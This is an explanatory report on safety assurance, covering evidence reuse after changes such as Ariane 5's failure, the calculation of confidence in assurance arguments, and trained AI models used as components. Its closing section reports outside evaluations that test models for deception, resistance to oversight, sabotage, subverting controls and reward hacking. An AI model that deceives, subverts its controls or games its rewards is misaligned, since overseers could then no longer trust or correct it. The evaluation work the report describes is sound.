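Suppose the robot company opens a second warehouse or corrects a fault in its person detector. Its long record of tests and safe operation comes from the old building or the old program. That evidence still counts if the conditions it depended on have stayed the same or become easier for the component. To judge this, the company has to know what those conditions were, and engineers have sometimes been badly wrong about them.

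### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their design, especially the software, was almost the same as on the older Ariane 4.

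The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number could not reach that limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit, which had identical hardware and software, shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, so the computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

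Ariane 5 did not need the calculation, which was part of a function that aligns the units before launch. On earlier Ariane rockets, this function kept running for a while after lift-off so that a late pause in the countdown would not force a new alignment of 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown, but its engineers kept the function so that its software would match the earlier rockets' software.

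Several decisions contributed to the accident, and each had a reason behind it:

| Decision | Ground for confidence | Assumption nobody checked for Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the conversion unprotected | Analysis of the program | The number would stay within the limit |
| Keep the alignment function running after lift-off | Good record on Ariane 4 | The function would do no harm on the new flight path |
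| Shut down a unit after any error | An identical backup | Errors come from random hardware faults, which rarely affect both units at once |
| Leave the real units out of simulations of the whole flight | Tests of the units alone, and their use on Ariane 4 | Those tests and flights covered Ariane 5's conditions |

Engineers based the first decision on an analysis that found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the inquiry board found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data in this analysis. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification, so the supplier was not required to test against it. When investigators simulated the units' software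 with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way.

Schäbe and Braband suppose that the units worked on all 116 Ariane 4 missions, some of which took place after the accident. By the 3/p rule, that record would support the claim that they fail on no more than about 1 in 39 flights. Even 10,000 Ariane 4 flights would have revealed nothing about this fault, because it could not appear on Ariane 4's flight path.

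### Reusing a component's evidence

Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, point out that evidence for safety-critical software costs far more to produce and check than the program costs to write. A company that reuses only the program therefore saves little. But much of the evidence applies to only one system. Their example is a program that estimates the fuel level in heavy vehicles, which can become hard to control if the engine stops. Suppose a manufacturer wants to use the same program in a new vehicle with a different processor:

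| Existing evidence | What the manufacturer can do with it |
|---|---|
| A review showing that the tests cover the requirements | Reuse it |
| Results of the tests | Run the tests again, since the machine code will be different |
| Measurements of memory use and running time | Measure again, and use the old figures only as a guide when choosing components |
| Analysis of how the program could contribute to an accident | Repeat it for the new vehicle |

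The manufacturer can sort the evidence in this way only if someone recorded where each result came from. Graydon and Bate therefore want a component's contract to contain more than assumptions and guarantees. For Ariane's inertial reference unit, it might have recorded:

- the exact hardware, software version, compiler and compiler settings;
- the highest horizontal speed at which the unit would work while the alignment function was running;
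- how the unit fails, which was to shut down and send diagnostic data in place of measurements;
- the tests or analysis behind each guarantee, how much confidence they justify, and whether the guarantee is confirmed or still a design target.

The second item would have shown the Ariane 5 engineers that the unit did not suit their rocket. The inquiry board concluded that suppliers should have to declare such limits for every mission-critical device.

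In Graydon and Bate's account, developers can reuse a component's safety argument under three conditions. First, meeting the requirement that the component's makers assumed must be enough to meet the new system's actual requirement. Second, the new system must meet the recorded assumptions. Third, a new safety analysis must find nothing else in the new setting that undermines the evidence. This analysis is needed because developers never record every assumption. On Ariane, the partners had agreed to leave three variables unprotected, but outside reviewers could hardly have found the reasoning for that decision among so many documents.

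### Between full reuse and none

In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) interpret IEC 61508 as accepting a record of use only if the system and the conditions of use are identical to those in the record. They find this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record should usually count for something.

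A company can keep some of its old evidence by asking which claims a change affects. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) recommends this for driverless cars when engineers retrain the software or replace a sensor. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly proposes linking each change in a robot to checks of the safeguards that the change affects. If the example robot moves to a warehouse with dimmer lights, the company needs new evidence about the detector, but the proof about the stop controller is still valid.

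The company could still learn something from the detector's old record, even though the lighting has changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, published in August 2026 by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, describes a way to work out how much. The method extends conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the worst case consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs, to a component that moves from one setting to another.

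Their example is a driverless car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car itself does not change. An assessor wants to show that it fails in no more than 1 summer scenario in 1,000, and starts with three beliefs:

- 80% confidence that it fails in at most 1 winter scenario in 10,000;
- 80% confidence that it fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 10,000;
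- 90% confidence that its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

The third belief depends on weather and traffic. Difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao found that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios were worth about 120 summer ones. The old record therefore saves some testing, but far less than its size suggests. We can see why from the worst case that Salako and colleagues had earlier derived for beliefs of this kind. With the numbers in this example, it consists of four possibilities:

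| Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Probability before any driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Never fails | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

The car is good enough for summer in the first two rows, so the assessor starts 80% confident that it is. A single success in winter rules out the second row, and confidence drops to about 78%. Further successes make the third row less likely, so confidence rises again. But it levels off, because only summer driving can count against the last row, in which the car is perfect in winter and inadequate in summer.

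More winter driving without a failure can even lower confidence. A perfect winter record fits the last row slightly better than the first, since a car with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 should eventually fail. Without any summer driving, confidence peaks at about 83% after 2,200 winter scenarios. By 10,000, it has fallen to 72%, lower than before the car had driven at all.

The same table suggests that some of the published percentages are too high. For a car with 200 failure-free summer scenarios, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* gives 84.4% confidence without any winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. The four possibilities satisfy all three beliefs but give only 82.7% and 84.7%, so the guaranteed confidence cannot exceed those figures. By this calculation, the winter record is worth about 160 summer scenarios, which is close enough to 120 that the practical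 conclusion stays the same.

### A stronger form of "no worse"

Few people would believe that a car is likely to be inadequate in summer because it was perfect in winter. The worst case includes this possibility because the assessor's third belief does not rule it out. The 90% applies across all the winter failure rates the car might have, so the assessor could be much less sure of the comparison if the winter rate were very low.

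In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) examined the stronger belief that, whatever the old failure rate is, there is a 90% chance that the new one is no higher. In their example, more successes in the old setting always increased confidence under this belief, up to a limit. For a very long old record, the limit comes from the previous section's formula for a single component, with θ, the assessor's starting confidence, replaced by the confidence that the new failure rate is no higher.

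For the car, winter driving alone can never raise confidence above 90%. If the car completes 1,000 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence is at least 90.8% with no winter record and approaches 95.7% with a very long winter record. The gap narrows as the car completes more summer scenarios.

### What could justify the belief

The idea that a new system should be no worse than an old one is common in regulation. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simpler approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French law requires changes to a railway to leave it at least as safe as before. But Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified their confidence that the new system was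 no worse.

The number should depend on the reason for the belief. Salako and colleagues discuss several reasons, which could apply to the robot as follows:

| Reason to expect no loss of safety | Example | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers corrected known faults | The detector now recognises people carrying boxes | The correction introduced another fault |
| Engineers added an independent safety device | A second detector can also stop the robot | The new device interferes with the old one |
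| The old setting was deliberately harsher | The tests included more crouching people than the warehouse does | Engineers misjudged which situations are difficult |
| The new setting seems milder | The second warehouse has better lighting | It has a hazard that the first one lacked |
| Engineers used better methods | A new team rewrote the controller with stricter checks | The old controller was unusually good, or the new one is unusually poor |

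Corrected faults and an added safety device can support the stronger belief, because they should help however good the old version was. Harsher tests can support it too, if engineers know which situations cause failures. Better methods justify only the weaker belief, because they improve programs in general but may not have improved this one. According to Salako and colleagues, a milder setting also justifies only the weaker belief when little is known about how the component works. They warn assessors not to pick whichever form of the belief gives the best result.

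The belief also has to be about the right hazard. A second detector should make the robot miss fewer people, but it may also cause more sudden stops. Many updates aren't meant to improve safety at all. If the company changes the software to make the robot faster, it has no reason to assume that the robot is still as safe.

### Software updates

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* leaves software updates for future work, but the earlier papers by Salako and colleagues cover them, with the old and new versions in place of winter and summer. The belief that an update is no worse than the old version can be wrong, even in an industry as careful as aviation. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flown by JetBlue briefly pitched down without a command. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, attributes the underlying problem to "a susceptibility introduced by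 a software update" in an onboard computer. The aircraft lost only a little height, but EASA warned that in the worst case such a movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear. It banned the affected version of the computer, L104, and required airlines to replace it with L103+. Flights with the earlier software could not have revealed a weakness that the update introduced.

The robot company can check an update to its detector more directly. If it kept the sensor recordings from its 42,800 test demands, it can run the new version on them and look for people whom the old version detected and the new one misses. Any such person is evidence against the claim that the new version is no worse. However, *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that developers who use test results to adapt a system need fresh evidence afterwards, or a statistical correction. If the engineers keep adjusting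 the detector until it passes, it may have improved only on those recordings.

Frequent updates make the belief harder to sustain. If each update independently has a 1% chance of making the detector worse, the chance that at least one of ten updates will do so is nearly 10%. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with the previous one would help the company notice a series of small losses. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe using evidence across several changes as an unsolved problem, especially when only some of the changes are meant to improve safety.

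### If the belief is wrong

Suppose the driverless car fails in 1 in 1,000 difficult scenarios and never in an easy one. Its failure rate is then 0.00014 in winter and 0.00009 in summer, so it seems safe to assume that the car will do no worse in summer. But suppose the assessor has overlooked children playing in the street, who appear in 2% of summer scenarios and never in winter, and the car fails in 1 in 100 of these. This adds 0.0002 to the summer rate, making it 0.00029, about twice the winter rate, even though there is less rain in summer.

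The calculation cannot correct this mistake, because it takes the stated 90% as given. Someone who was 99.9% sure that Ariane 5 would be no harder on the inertial reference units than Ariane 4 would have been wrong, however cautiously they treated everything else. Littlewood and colleagues mention Ariane as a case where this belief was wrong.

An assessor can be right that a new program is no worse than the old one and still become overconfident in it. Littlewood and colleagues showed that it is optimistic to start from the same beliefs about both programs and then update them with tests of the new one, even though this may seem cautious. In one of their examples, the old program's expected pfd is about 1 in 1,000. If the new program passes 100,000 tests, this shortcut gives an expected pfd of about 0.000009, while the worst case is 0.000026, roughly three times as high. The shortcut is optimistic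 because an improved program may still be inadequate but fail less often than a bad old one would. Its faults are then harder to expose, so a run of successful tests is weaker evidence that they are absent.

An assessor can limit the damage from wrongly believing that old evidence applies in a new setting by testing the component under the conditions that differ most between the two. For Ariane 5, the main difference was the flight path. The inquiry board concluded that if the supplier had tested the unit on the ground with simulated signals for the predicted flight, the test would have exposed the fault before launch.

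## How does confidence in the parts add up to confidence in the system?

Suppose the robot company has finished its work on the three components. Its assessor is 97% confident that the brake unit meets its own failure budget, 99% confident that the controller does and 95% confident that the detector does. These figures are invented, but a company with good evidence might reach similar ones. The company now needs to work out how confident it can be that the robot fails to stop on no more than 1 demand in 10,000.

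### When every claim has to hold

The most conservative calculation adds the probabilities that each part misses its budget. Imagine 1,000 robots that all fit what the assessor knows. The brake misses its budget in 30 of them, the controller in 10 and the detector in 50. If no robot has more than one inadequate part, 90 robots have an inadequate part and 910 have none, so the assessor can be 91% confident that all three parts meet their budgets. Confidence cannot be lower than this, because any overlap between the three groups would leave more robots with no inadequate part. The detector alone limits it to 95%, because it is inadequate in 50 robots.

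If the doubts are independent, the assessor can multiply the confidences instead:

0.97 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.912

The two results are almost the same because the doubts are small. The company therefore loses little by adding them together, and this way it does not have to show how they are related.

The remaining 9% is the chance that some part exceeds its share of the failure budget. Even then, the robot might still meet its target, because another part could fail less often than its share allows. Confidence that the robot meets its target is therefore at least 91%, as long as the two side-claims in the company's argument are true.

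Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the warehouse satisfies every assumption in the contracts, and 90% confident that the list of parts and interactions is complete. Adding the doubt about these two side-claims raises the total doubt to 24%, which leaves 76% confidence. More than half of the doubt now comes from claims that are not about any single component.

### Why long arguments score badly

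Real arguments contain far more than five claims. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) collects figures for six published arguments, which average 110 pieces of evidence. If an assessor were 99% confident in each piece and the main claim needed them all, multiplying the confidences would give 33% confidence in that claim, and adding the doubts would give zero. To reach 95% by adding doubts, the assessor would need about 99.95% confidence in each piece.

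Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out two odd consequences of both calculations. The result depends only on the figures at the bottom of the argument, however engineers arrange the claims above them, and deleting a branch raises it. Suppose the company supports its claim about the controller with a proof that gives 90% confidence and tests that give 81%. Multiplying these gives 73%, so discarding the tests would appear to raise confidence to 90%. But the proof and the tests can together justify about 98% confidence if their weaknesses are independent.

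Some of the fall comes from how people choose the figures. If the company divides its claim about the detector into ten narrower claims, an assessor should spread the 5% doubt among them, at about 0.5% each. An assessor who instead gives each claim 95%, because that feels like a normal level of confidence, ends up with 60% after multiplying. But part of the fall is real, because a conclusion that truly depends on 110 separate facts can be wrong in 110 ways.

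### Choosing a calculation to fit the claims

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. In the method they published in December 2025, assessors first ask why a claim has several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby treat each way a claim could be false as a concern, and confidence as the share of concerns that the evidence eliminates, giving more weight to more likely concerns.

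Sometimes the subclaims are diverse evidence for one claim. For example, engineers might use both tests and static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to show that software contains no unreachable code. A concern remains only if both methods miss it, so the assessor multiplies the doubts. With 95% confidence from the tests and 90% from the analysis, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. If the analysis eliminates only concerns that the tests have already eliminated, which Bloomfield and Rushby call containment, confidence stays at 95%.

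In other arguments, each subclaim covers a separate group of concerns (a partition), such as those about one hazard. The assessor then averages the confidence in the subclaims, weighting each by its group's share of the total concern.

Subclaims can also form a chain. To keep a robot with a worn brake out of the aisles, someone must notice the wear, report it, and have the robot taken out of service. Each step matters only if the earlier ones succeed, so the assessor judges the confidence in each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiplies these values together. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a case from Barrett and colleagues, a procedure for withdrawing a dangerous AI function.

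They compare the calculations for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how the doubts are related | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All must hold, and the doubts are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitions with equal weights | Average | 0.85 |
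| Partitions with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| Containment | Take the highest | 0.9 |
| Diverse evidence for one claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

In the chain, 0.89 is the confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third if the first two are true.

The doubt ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150, so the choice of calculation can matter far more than any of the three inputs. A company that wanted a high score could claim that its evidence is diverse. To guard against this, Bloomfield and Rushby require a side-claim that the subclaims are related as the calculation assumes, and they multiply the result by the confidence in that side-claim.

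This last step can lower confidence too much. If the assessor is 90% confident that the tests and the static analysis are diverse enough, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule reduces 99.5% to about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% that the tests alone would justify. But if the two are not independent, the company still has the tests and loses only the benefit of the analysis. Allowing for this gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

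### Weighted averages and the robot's parts

Bloomfield and Rushby list the components of a larger system among the things that can form partitions. The company might therefore take a weighted average for the robot, using each part's share of the failure budget as its weight:

0.2 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.958

This average cannot be the probability that all three parts meet their budgets. If it were, only 42 of the 1,000 imagined robots would have an inadequate part, but 50 have an inadequate detector. A good brake and controller raise the average without making the detector any better.

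The formula is valid, but each input should be the confidence within a partition, meaning the share of that partition's concerns that the evidence eliminates. Suppose a new robot always has exactly one fault, equally likely to be any of 1,000 possible faults. The company's checks would find 97% of the possible brake faults, 99% of the controller faults and 95% of the detector faults, and the engineers correct every fault the checks find.

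| | Possible faults | Faults the checks would miss | Chance that a fault remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake unit | 200 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Controller | 100 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Detector | 700 | 35 | 3.5% |
| Whole robot | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% |

Confidence in the robot is now 95.8%, which matches the weighted average. But the chance that the brake is free of faults is 99.4% rather than 97%, because most robots never had a brake fault. Adding the doubts about the three parts gives 4.2%, which also leaves 95.8% confidence, so the two calculations agree once their inputs are consistent.

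The robot company's assessor stated the probability that each part meets its budget, so the company should add the doubts and claim 91% confidence that all three parts do. Even with the right inputs, the weighted average would be too high if a robot could start with several faults. With two independent faults, the chance of finding both would be 0.958 × 0.958, or about 92%.

A weighted average works well when only one of several situations can occur on a given demand. Suppose the next person in the robot's path has a 95% chance of being in clear view and a 5% chance of crouching behind a pallet. If the assessor is 99.9% confident that the robot will stop in the first case and 90% confident in the second, overall confidence is about 99.4%. A weighted average doesn't suit the robot's three parts, because the robot needs all three on every demand.

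### Representing dependence and ignorance

An assessor who knows how the doubts are linked can model those links in a Bayesian network. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the company has misunderstood the warehouse so badly that none of the three parts will meet its budget there, and any other doubts are independent. Confidence in the individual parts can still be 97%, 99% and 95%, but confidence in all three together rises from 91.2% to about 93.1% because some of the doubts coincide. For diverse evidence, the same kind of link would lower confidence, since one mistake could undermine both legs.

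Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these networks when subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways. Their example, which uses invented figures, models how test results depend on the program and on the means of judging its output. An incorrect program passes 33% of the time, but only 13% of the time if the engineers first make sure the specification is easy to test against. An ordinary argument does not record such links, so someone who understands the system has to build the network by hand.

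A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An assessor might give a 50% chance both to a claim that nobody has investigated and to one with strong evidence on both sides. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting the assessor leave some belief uncommitted. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) illustrates this with an indicator light. An observer might assign 0.2 to "on" and 0.5 to "off", and leave the remaining 0.3 uncommitted between the two.

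Subjective logic, a related approach, expresses an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. It also includes a base rate, the probability to assume before there is any evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give the usual way to turn observations into an opinion. With r observations for a claim and s against it, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and the rest is uncertainty:

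| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 for, none against | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 98 for, none against | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 49 for, 49 against | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Herd and colleagues wanted rules for carrying such opinions through a whole argument. For each link between two claims, the assessor states how strongly to believe the upper claim if the lower one is true, and how strongly if it is false. Other rules cover cases where all the subclaims must hold, where one of several alternatives is enough, and where several sources of evidence support the same claim.

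In their worked example, Herd and colleagues put 5% uncertainty on each link. Even with full belief in all three pieces of evidence, belief in the main claim was only 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 was uncertainty. With more mixed evidence, belief was 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. These results are more informative than a single percentage, but confidence still falls with each link added to the argument. The rules for combining subclaims and accumulating evidence also assume that the evidence is independent, which they say is often false, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset.

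### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods of calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages. They took the inventors' examples, changed some details and checked whether the results were still plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods. The other three had no worked example that they could reproduce and adapt.

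In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway considered a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence about all of them, a Dempster-Shafer method gave the safety claim a score of 0.801. When they assumed that the evidence about one hazard was very probably inadequate, the score fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable. The problem barely affected the score because the evidence about the other hazards was good.

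They then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard. Nothing about the system or the evidence had changed, but the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079.

In another method, an assessor stated how confident they were that the list of hazards was complete. Reducing this figure from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Someone who has almost no confidence in the list can hardly be 86% sure that the system is safe.

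Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the methods work. One method's inventors ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but used the same data to set up the method and to assess it. Another method's inventors gave a presentation to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Neither team compared calculated confidence with what later happened to real systems. Assessors also lacked a reliable source for the figures they had to supply.

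Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples involve arguments that nobody should have scored. Under their approach, assessors would reject an argument with an unsupported claim about a hazard before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply by the confidence in the list of hazards, so the result in the last example would fall from about 90% to below 0.1%.

Graydon and Holloway's objection about how engineers divide up hazards also applies to equal-weight averages. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if engineers replace the first with ten smaller claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply, less convincingly, that this example is contrived because real arguments divide naturally and confidence in the smaller claims would differ. A better answer is that the ten smaller claims should share the weight of the one they replace,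 which keeps the average at 72.5%, though someone still has to justify the weights.

An initial soundness check deals with the extreme cases, but it could still miss a moderately weak claim. Suppose a system needs 20 claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in 19 of them and 60% in the last. The average is 93%, but the chance that all 20 are true cannot exceed 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that adding doubts or multiplying confidences can be a useful extra check, because a single weak claim sharply lowers the overall confidence under either method.

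### What practitioners do

Few people who write or review safety arguments calculate confidence. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. All 19 had used reviews, 12 had searched systematically for objections, and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system.

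Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of numerical methods. Some doubted that the methods worked or that experts could supply sensible inputs, and one expected trouble defending a figure such as 86% to a regulator. Others feared that managers would trust a figure simply because it looked scientific, and some thought that having a number with no basis in reality was worse than having none.

Two of the participants had used such a method on a real system, and neither was among these critics. One liked it, and the other's opinion was unclear. Diemert and colleagues recruited people through their own professional contacts, so the group may not be typical. Still, the critics' doubts about inputs and reliability match what Graydon and Holloway found.

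The interviews give stronger support for searching for objections. One participant's organisation had already produced safety cases for several releases of a product when it first tried this. It found about 25 problems it had not seen before, and around 12 were difficult to fix.

Thirteen participants also mentioned the extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence. Diemert and Weber later estimated how much work numerical methods might take for an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence:

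| Method | Decisions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Certus, their own method, in which assessors can use words such as "high" | 390 | 13 |
| A Bayesian network | 480 | 14 |
| A Dempster-Shafer method | 735 | 26 |

In these typical cases, software fills in many of the settings. Without that help, an assessor using Certus could have to make more than 10,000 decisions.

Diemert and Weber assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and half a minute for each decision about how claims combine, without timing real assessors. The Dempster-Shafer method takes longest mainly because it requires two judgements about each piece of evidence. If an assessor could make both in five minutes, the total would fall to about 15 hours. A few days' work seems reasonable for a safety-critical system, so doubt about the result's reliability is probably a more serious obstacle than the time.

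### Objections first, numbers second

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, assessors calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is sound. The evidence must support the lowest claims, and at each step the subclaims and side-claim must together guarantee the claim above, because a step that only makes the claim likely leaves a gap that might hide a hazard. Assessors also search for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim or step might be wrong.

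Suppose an inspector notices that rain makes the warehouse floor wet near the loading doors. This is a defeater for the side-claim that the warehouse satisfies the contracts, because the brake's contract assumes a dry floor. Until the company resolves it, assessors must treat both the side-claim and the main claim about the robot as unsupported. The company could keep the robot away from the doors or obtain evidence that the brake works on a wet floor. An assessor who relied only on numbers might instead lower confidence in the side-claim from 95% to 90%, which would reduce the total for the robot from 76% to 71% without addressing the hazard.

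Some doubts can remain if the company records them and shows that the risk is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of static analysis warnings that a person has to review. Ten might be acceptable, but a hundred might not. They want assessors to be confident that no credible new information would change the decision, but some of the people Diemert and colleagues interviewed said it is hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters.

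An assessor can follow a similar approach without probabilities. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) labels each claim true, false or uncertain. A claim can be labelled true or false on the evidence only if the evidence is consistent, has a clear interpretation, and comes from a trustworthy source and a suitable method. If the reason for inferring one claim from others is not established, the inferred claim is uncertain, however good the evidence for the others.

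Hafver and colleagues tried this approach on an argument that a program could find cracks as well as a human inspector. The program had matched experts who looked at the same photographs, but the experts might have found more cracks by examining the structure itself. The researchers therefore labelled the main claim uncertain, because a high score on the photographs could not rule this out. They have not yet tested the approach on real cases.

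Rough numbers help a company see which of several doubts matters most, which it cannot do with only three labels. Once the robot company has dealt with the wet floor, it might be able to afford either more detector tests or a second hazard analysis. If the tests would raise confidence in the detector from 95% to 98%, they would remove 3 of the 24 percentage points of doubt about the robot. If the second analysis would raise confidence in the list of parts and interactions from 90% to 95%, it would remove 5, so the company should probably pay for the analysis first.

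## Which grounds are available when the component is a trained AI model?

Suppose the robot company builds its person detector on a vision model bought from an AI company. The supplier made the model by training a neural network, a large mathematical function, on example pictures. Training adjusted the function's parameters, which can number in the millions or billions, until its answers mostly matched the examples. Nobody wrote rules for what a person looks like, whereas a programmer wrote every instruction in the stop controller. The company can still base its confidence in the detector on the supplier, proofs and data, but each of these sources has gaps that are absent for a brake or a controller.

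### What a model's supplier provides

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities, known weaknesses and safety test results. Outsiders carry out some of these tests. OpenAI has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception, resistance to oversight, long tasks without supervision, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Apollo Research, which tests whether models pursue hidden aims, lists similar work in *Scheming research*. In July 2026, it assessed GPT-5.6 for strategic deception and sabotage.

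These results matter to anyone who lets a model act on its own, but they are almost no help in estimating how often a detector misses a person crouching behind a pallet. System cards rarely cover a use as specific as the robot's.

The supplier may also retrain the model or withdraw it. AI companies often let customers keep a dated version for a while and announce when they will retire it. Once that version is retired, the robot company's test record covers a component it can no longer buy. Ten robots take about six weeks to run the 42,800 test demands, so the company needs considerably more notice than that to test a replacement.

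### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this exchange compulsory. Since 2 August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose AI models have had to give companies that build on their models up-to-date documentation of each model's abilities and limits. For models already on the market before that date, suppliers have until 2 August 2027. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

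Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and the supplier of any AI component in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. High-risk systems include many AI components that protect people's safety in regulated products. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the EU has moved to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

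The Act does not require the supplier to state how often its model misses people in a dim aisle. The robot company would have to negotiate for results broken down by lighting and posture, and for prompt notice of failures that other customers report.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In autumn 2026, two AI companies agreed to let outsiders examine much more than the finished model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace. METR will publish its conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs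 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to remove some sensitive details.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI's tests can bring out this behaviour. It will also look for signs of subversion in OpenAI's internal use of the models, and investigate whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

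Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Transluce will assess how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had said he would grant. Apollo Research has at least secured the right to explain publicly what limits applied to its work.

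An earlier review shows what reviewers can learn from internal documents. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but only readers of the private report could see how close the estimate was to two.

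METR's reviews can also lead to corrections. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of models automating research and development. In an updated review, it anticipated changes to the public report.

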